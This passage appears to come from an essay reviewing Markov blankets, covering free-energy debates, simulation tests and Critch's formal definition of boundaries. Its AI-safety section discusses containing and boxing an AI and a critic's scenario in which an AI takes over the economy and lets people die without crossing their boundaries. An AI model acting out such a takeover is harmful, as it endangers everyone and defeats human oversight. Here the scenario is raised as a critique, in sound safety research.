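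Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepts that the free energy principle is at its core a modelling method that works in this way, but rejects the conclusion that its scope is limited. As Ramstead presents the argument for that conclusion, the principle applies only to systems with blankets, and some interesting systems have none, so it does not apply to them. A candle flame might be an example, because its material and edge are constantly changing. Ramstead denies that such systems lack blankets, citing the proof that sufficiently large systems almost always have approximate ones.

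Ramstead also suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". For instance, when the brain monitors the body, bodily states count as external even though they are inside the organism.

This reply counters the charge that the principle covers too little, but it strengthens the opposite worry that the principle covers too much. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one does not distinguish an organism from a candle flame. And if the states of one's own body can count as external, the blanket need not be near the skin.

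### A test on self-replicating chemical spots

Most of this debate concerns what a blanket would mean if there were one. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, had warned that a system with a clear physical boundary may not have a blanket at all. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, checked this in a simulation of two chemicals that react and spread across a surface:

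$$\begin{aligned}
\dot u &= F(1-u) - uv^2 + D_u\nabla^2 u\\
\dot v &= uv^2 - (F+k)v + D_v\nabla^2 v
\end{aligned}$$

Here u and v are the concentrations of the two chemicals. The last term in each equation describes diffusion. The term uv² represents a reaction that uses up the first chemical to make more of the second, and the remaining terms supply the first chemical and remove the second. With suitable settings, the second chemical gathers into round spots that grow, divide, compete for the first chemical and die. These spots are about as close to organisms as such a simple system can get, and they have visible edges.

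Pearson took 500 snapshots of one long run, which gave 96,315 observations of spots. For each spot, the inside was the average of v in its core, and the outside was the average in a ring just beyond its edge. The proposed blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge. Pearson then estimated the conditional mutual information between inside and outside given the flux, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This is zero for an exact blanket.

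| What is known | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux made the inside and outside about 73% more dependent, because the flux is a collider. It depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so once you know the flux, learning the concentration on one side gives you information about the other. Ordinary linear correlation would have missed this, since by that measure the flux seemed to remove about 38% of the variance that inside and outside share. The concentrations at the edge are not a collider of this kind, but knowing them removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

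The way the edges were drawn might have produced this result, because Pearson's method of separating touching spots places each edge partly by reference to the neighbouring spots. A different method gave a similar result, with the flux raising the dependence from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

The test has several limits. Pearson reduced the edge to two numbers, and a complete record of the concentrations around it might account for dependence between the inside and the outside that those two numbers miss. Pearson also reduced the inside and the outside to one number each, but this should not create dependence, because for fixed regions, summaries of two things cannot share more information than the things themselves. The test covers a single instant, so it does not rule out a path blanket. The equations also contain no randomness, whereas Friston assumes a system with random noise.

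Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating the inside as if it encoded a belief about the outside. Averaged over 689 divisions, this free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might expect if the spots were managing their own survival. But a simple measure of how far a spot differs from the average spot gave almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.934. Nothing in the equations refers to beliefs, so the result illustrates Raja and colleagues' worry that a well-behaved free energy can be calculated whether or not anything is being inferred.

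Pearson did find that a band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius (roughly 21 pixels) worked as a blanket. Pearson measured how much the inside depended on the region beyond bands of different widths, given the flux and a summary of the concentrations in the band, and did the same for comparison with discs of equal size placed where there was no spot.

| Dependence (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
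|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Discs without a spot | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

(The negative values are estimation noise. The first value for spots is higher than 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently here.)

The empty discs also had blankets, but thinner ones. Pearson attributes the screening to diffusion, which acts only between neighbouring points and so produces such bands everywhere, not only around spots. The only feature specific to the spots is that their influence reaches about 8 pixels further.

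## How Critch defines an agent's boundary, and the problem of agents that move

Andrew Critch came to Markov blankets through AI safety. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he lists eight problems that a definition of boundaries might help solve. One is containment, or preventing an AI system from affecting the world except through approved channels. Another is corrigibility, or building a system that cooperates when people try to correct it. A corrigible system should not tamper with its operators' thinking about whether to correct it, which Critch describes as respecting a boundary around that thinking.

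Critch also hopes that very different agents could agree to respect each other's boundaries. Most preferences are specific to the agent that has them, but anyone can in principle measure how much information passes between two systems. Critch conjectures that colonies of living things therefore tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, but labels this speculation. Testing the conjecture would require a definition of a boundary that doesn't mention preferences.

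### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch models the world as a Markov chain and divides its complete state at each time step into four parts: the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. These correspond to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states. Two quantities measure how much influence bypasses the boundary:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Infil} &= \operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)\\
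\text{Exfil} &= \operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)
\end{aligned}$$

I is conditional mutual information, and Agg combines the values for different times, for example by averaging them. Infiltration is how much the environment's present state helps you predict the system's next state when you know the system's present state, including what it is sensing. Exfiltration is the same measure with the system and the environment swapped.

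For example, suppose a guard in a booth keeps a log of whether a gate is open. Each minute the gate is open or shut at random, with equal probability. A screen shows whether the gate was open a minute ago, and the guard copies this into the log. The log is V, the screen is P and the gate is E. The guard does nothing else, so we can ignore A. Infiltration is zero because the screen alone determines the next entry. Now suppose that in one minute out of ten, chosen at random, the guard looks out of the window instead, logs the gate's present state and marks the entry as an eyewitness report. The gate's state carries one bit of information, and it bypasses the screen a tenth of the time, so infiltration averages 0.1 bits a minute.

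If infiltration and exfiltration are both low, the boundary is what Critch calls an "approximate directed Markov blanket". If both are zero, the four parts influence each other in the pattern that Friston's equations describe. Both can be zero without an instantaneous blanket. The three leaky tanks have no instantaneous blanket, but in a version where the water moves in discrete steps, they have no infiltration or exfiltration, because each tank's next level depends only on its present level and that of the tank above. Critch's definition therefore avoids much of the dispute about how common blankets are.

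### Decisions, and the trouble with rocks

A rock also has a boundary, since the weather affects its interior only through its surface, and that surface may outlast any animal's skin. To define a living system, Critch adds that the boundary and viscera must together make decisions that sustain both the boundary and the decision-making.

A decision rule takes the present values of V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next values of V and A. It cannot use E. Its description error is the difference between its predictions and what the system tends to do, measured for instance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This error can be zero only if infiltration is zero. For the rule to fit over a long period, the system must also avoid choices that would stop the rule from describing it. A bacterium that follows the rule "swim towards sugar" gets the energy to maintain its membrane, so the rule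 continues to apply. The long-term fit also depends on how the environment behaves, and Critch uses a matching "situation rule" for the environment to define what it means for a living system to have a niche.

A rock fails this test in spirit, because nothing it does helps to preserve it. But requiring a low description error does not exclude the rock, because the rule "stay as you are" describes it almost perfectly for centuries. We also need to know what the system would do if circumstances were different. DeepMind (2022) proposed such a definition, in which agents are systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. Dalcy, a writer on LessWrong, the online forum where Critch's work appeared, gives the example of a rock that exactly fits a pipe. The rock blocks the pipe effectively, but if you widen the pipe, it does not adjust to keep the pipe blocked.

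Critch's scheme looks like Friston's, but Critch rejects the idea that living things minimise free energy, for three reasons:

- Many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of optimising.
- Organisms can bargain with each other to save energy, and then spend it on goals of their own.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to preserve themselves as decision-makers, and not because they minimise surprise.

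The second reason does not seem to apply, since variational free energy is not the energy an organism burns. The third is a more substantial disagreement, although Friston would probably answer that a creature that stops functioning has entered a very surprising state.

### Two objections to the definition

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician working on the theory of agents, praised Critch's definition but objected to dividing the boundary into active and passive parts, because some parts may be controlled by both sides or by neither. Skin temperature, for example, depends on both the blood and the air. Garrabrant suggested defining the active part as the smallest part that carries all the information coming out, and the passive part as the smallest part that carries all the information going in. The two could overlap. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls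 it more, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. This always produces a division, but Garrabrant doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

Dalcy objects that mutual information depends on a distribution over possible histories of the world, which someone has to choose. If the gate in the earlier example stays shut in every history we consider, its state carries no information, so infiltration is zero even if the guard watches through the window all day. Dalcy's example comes from Lenia, a family of simulated worlds in which lifelike patterns form and move. If the only histories are ones in which a single pattern glides through empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world will appear to have good boundaries. Adding histories in which the pattern dodges bullets rules out these accidental boundaries, but then which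 boundaries we find depends on which dangers we include. Dalcy concludes that the histories should come from a causal model of the world's actual mechanisms, and that a test for boundaries should involve intervening on those mechanisms.

### Asking an AI to respect people's blankets

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) turns Critch's measure into a proposed safety rule. It defines boundary violations as infiltration across human Markov blankets, so an AI would have to locate people's blankets and avoid crossing them. Lakin acknowledges that real blankets leak (viruses get in, for example), but argues that people and bacteria actively try to reduce the leakage.

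The researcher known as davidad planned to use boundaries in the Open Agency Architecture, a scheme in which a powerful AI stays in a box and people extract only plans that provably meet safety criteria. One criterion would be not violating human boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad describes the goal as formalising rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. This is a much smaller task than teaching an AI all of human ethics. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the scheme could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside a person's Markov blanket. Davidad agrees that other rules would be needed, such as requirements for clean air and water.

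Infiltration is a poor measure of harm, however. The guard's harmless glance out of the window counts as infiltration, but someone who hacks the guard's screen can control everything in the log without causing any, because the false pictures arrive through the passive boundary. Lies and manipulation reach people in the same way. A commenter on Lakin's post similarly remarked that knowing attackers can only get in through the expected channels doesn't help much.

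Consent is another difficulty. An AI that simply protected boundaries might stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour. Critch's answer is that a crossing is not a violation if it follows the other party's decision rule, as when two single-celled organisms both open up to exchange DNA. Davidad wanted to build such "boundary protocols" into the rule, but did not see how to work out the mathematics. Even with them, the rule might not be enough. One critic imagines an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer support themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines, so that everyone dies without the AI having crossed anyone's boundary. Lakin replies that breaking a promise of support would be a kind of theft, but this relies on an idea of what people owe each other, which mutual information does not provide.

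### The grasshopper problem

All these proposals assume that we can draw a blanket around an agent. In November 2023 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that we usually can't, because agents move in response to what they meet.

Imagine a grasshopper on a strip of five cells of grass. It starts in cell 3. Each minute it looks at the cell to its left, and jumps there if that cell is in the shade. Otherwise it jumps right. Each cell is shaded half the time, at random. The probability of finding the grasshopper in each cell is then:

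| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 minute | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After 2 minutes | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Suppose our model of the world is a Bayesian network with one node for each cell at each time, fifteen in all, and we want to choose a set of nodes that contains the grasshopper and nothing else. If we choose cell 3, then cell 2, then cell 1, we are right only when the grasshopper jumps left twice, which happens a quarter of the time. To be sure of including it, we need all six nodes where it might be, but in any one history three of those contain only grass. On a longer strip, after ten jumps, we would need 66 nodes, of which 55 would contain only grass. This set has a Markov blanket, as every set does, but the blanket surrounds a widening area of the meadow rather than just the grasshopper.

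We can't draw the blanket after watching which way the grasshopper jumps, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in the model before we learn the values of its variables. Once we know all the values, everything is trivially independent of everything else, so any set would do. Demski argued that if we instead build a network with a node for the grasshopper itself, wherever it is, we have already identified the agent and don't need a blanket to find it.

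### Blankets made of computed variables

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument works only against structural blankets, which are sets of fixed nodes that cut a network in two. A blanket can also consist of variables computed from many nodes. For example, "skin temperature" means the temperature of the skin wherever the skin is. Critch's definition also permits such variables, since the boundary can be any function of the state of the world.

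Demski accepted this and added a note to the argument, saying the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. Wentworth, in turn, thought the simplest version of the idea was still missing something about "where the agent is".

Demski's remaining worry was that computed variables make it harder to say, as Critch wants to, that causal influence enters through one part of the boundary and leaves through another. One such variable is "the shade to the grasshopper's left". In a causal model, an arrow from this variable to the next jump means that setting the variable would change the jump. But we could set it either by holding a parasol over the neighbouring cell or by carrying the grasshopper to a shadier place. These have different effects on where the grasshopper ends up, so the model doesn't define a single effect of setting the variable. One suggestion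 in the discussion was to allow only computed variables whose changes each correspond consistently to changes in the underlying network. This would let us speak of inputs and outputs again, but somebody would still have to find variables that qualify.

### Labels that change over time

Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead take a practical approach in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Their algorithm labels every observed element, such as a particle or a point on a surface, as "inside", "blanket" or "outside". These labels can change from moment to moment, so they could move with the grasshopper. An element must be part of the blanket before it can go from inside to outside.

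The algorithm also summarises the outside, blanket and inside with three short lists of numbers, y, b and x, which change according to

$$\begin{pmatrix} y\\ b\\ x\end{pmatrix}_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{yy}&A_{yb}&0\\A_{by}&A_{bb}&A_{bx}\\0&A_{xb}&A_{xx}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} y\\ b\\ x\end{pmatrix}_t+\text{noise}$$

The two zeros prevent the inside and outside from influencing each other directly. Each element's observed behaviour depends only on the list that matches its label. The algorithm fits the labels, the lists and the matrix to data by variational inference. A typical system has a huge number of possible moving blankets, so the method selects the ones that give the simplest adequate description of the whole system. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that this selection principle does not come from the definition of a blanket.

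They tested the algorithm on four simulations:

- **Newton's cradle.** This is a row of five hanging balls, in which a ball swinging into one end knocks a ball out at the other. An earlier method with fixed blankets always picked out an object centred on the middle ball. The new one most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever end they were at, and the resting balls as the outside. The blanket existed only briefly, during collisions. The next most common solution made the resting balls the blanket, with the object at one end and the outside at the other.
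- **A burning fuse.** The algorithm labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its blanket. When the flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as labelling the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower.
- **The Lorenz attractor.** Here the only element is a single point that circles chaotically around one of two centres and occasionally switches between them. The algorithm called it "object" near one centre, "outside" near the other, and "blanket" on the way across.
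- **A simulated cell.** In a Lenia world made of particles, a random soup organised itself into a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and found five: the initial disorder, an early and a late form of the membrane, and an early and a late form of the nucleus.

The fuse test is the clearest success, because critics had used flames as a counterexample to blankets. The blanket follows the flame, which answers Eisenstat's argument in practice. The other results show that the labels need not mean what their names suggest. In the Lorenz test, the labels mark phases of a single point's motion, since a point has no inside or outside. The cell was divided into several objects, two of which were earlier forms of others, rather than identified as one object with its membrane as the blanket.

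The equations also treat the inside and outside symmetrically, so they don't identify which side is the agent. In the second solution for the cradle, swapping the labels on the two ends would change nothing. The basic algorithm also doesn't divide the blanket into inputs and outputs, so it leaves Demski's worry about causation largely unresolved.

To keep the calculation manageable, Beck and Ramstead assume that the lists change linearly, which makes the algorithm treat any nonlinear effect as noise. They also assume that the labels change independently of the lists, so without new data the algorithm can soon no longer identify which element has which label. Beck and Ramstead conclude that the algorithm divides systems up sensibly but is not reliable for prediction.

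### Newer attempts

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, looks for agents in unlabelled data by grouping variables that share a lot of information. The method then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. In simulations with simple artificial agents, it quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also merged agents that behaved identically, just as it would count separate solar panels responding to the same sun as one agent. Either mistake would matter to an AI meant to respect each person's boundary, since people interact all the time. Zarncke says that the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data, and that missing a common cause could put a boundary in the wrong place.

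Other papers change the target of the search. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a blanket exists with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, which measures how independent the inside and outside are there. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adds requirements to Beck and Ramstead's algorithm so that a designer can look for the boundary that would make a product work. When the data are weak, those requirements largely determine which boundary the algorithm finds. That is useful for designing a cup, but an AI that had to find people's boundaries would need a result that didn't depend on the AI's own purposes.

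*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes describing a system at the scale where its states carry the most information about their effects. It argues that in systems under selection pressure, blankets form at that scale. If this is right, it would help with finding the variables that make up an agent's blanket without already knowing where the agent is, a problem that Wentworth's reply left open.
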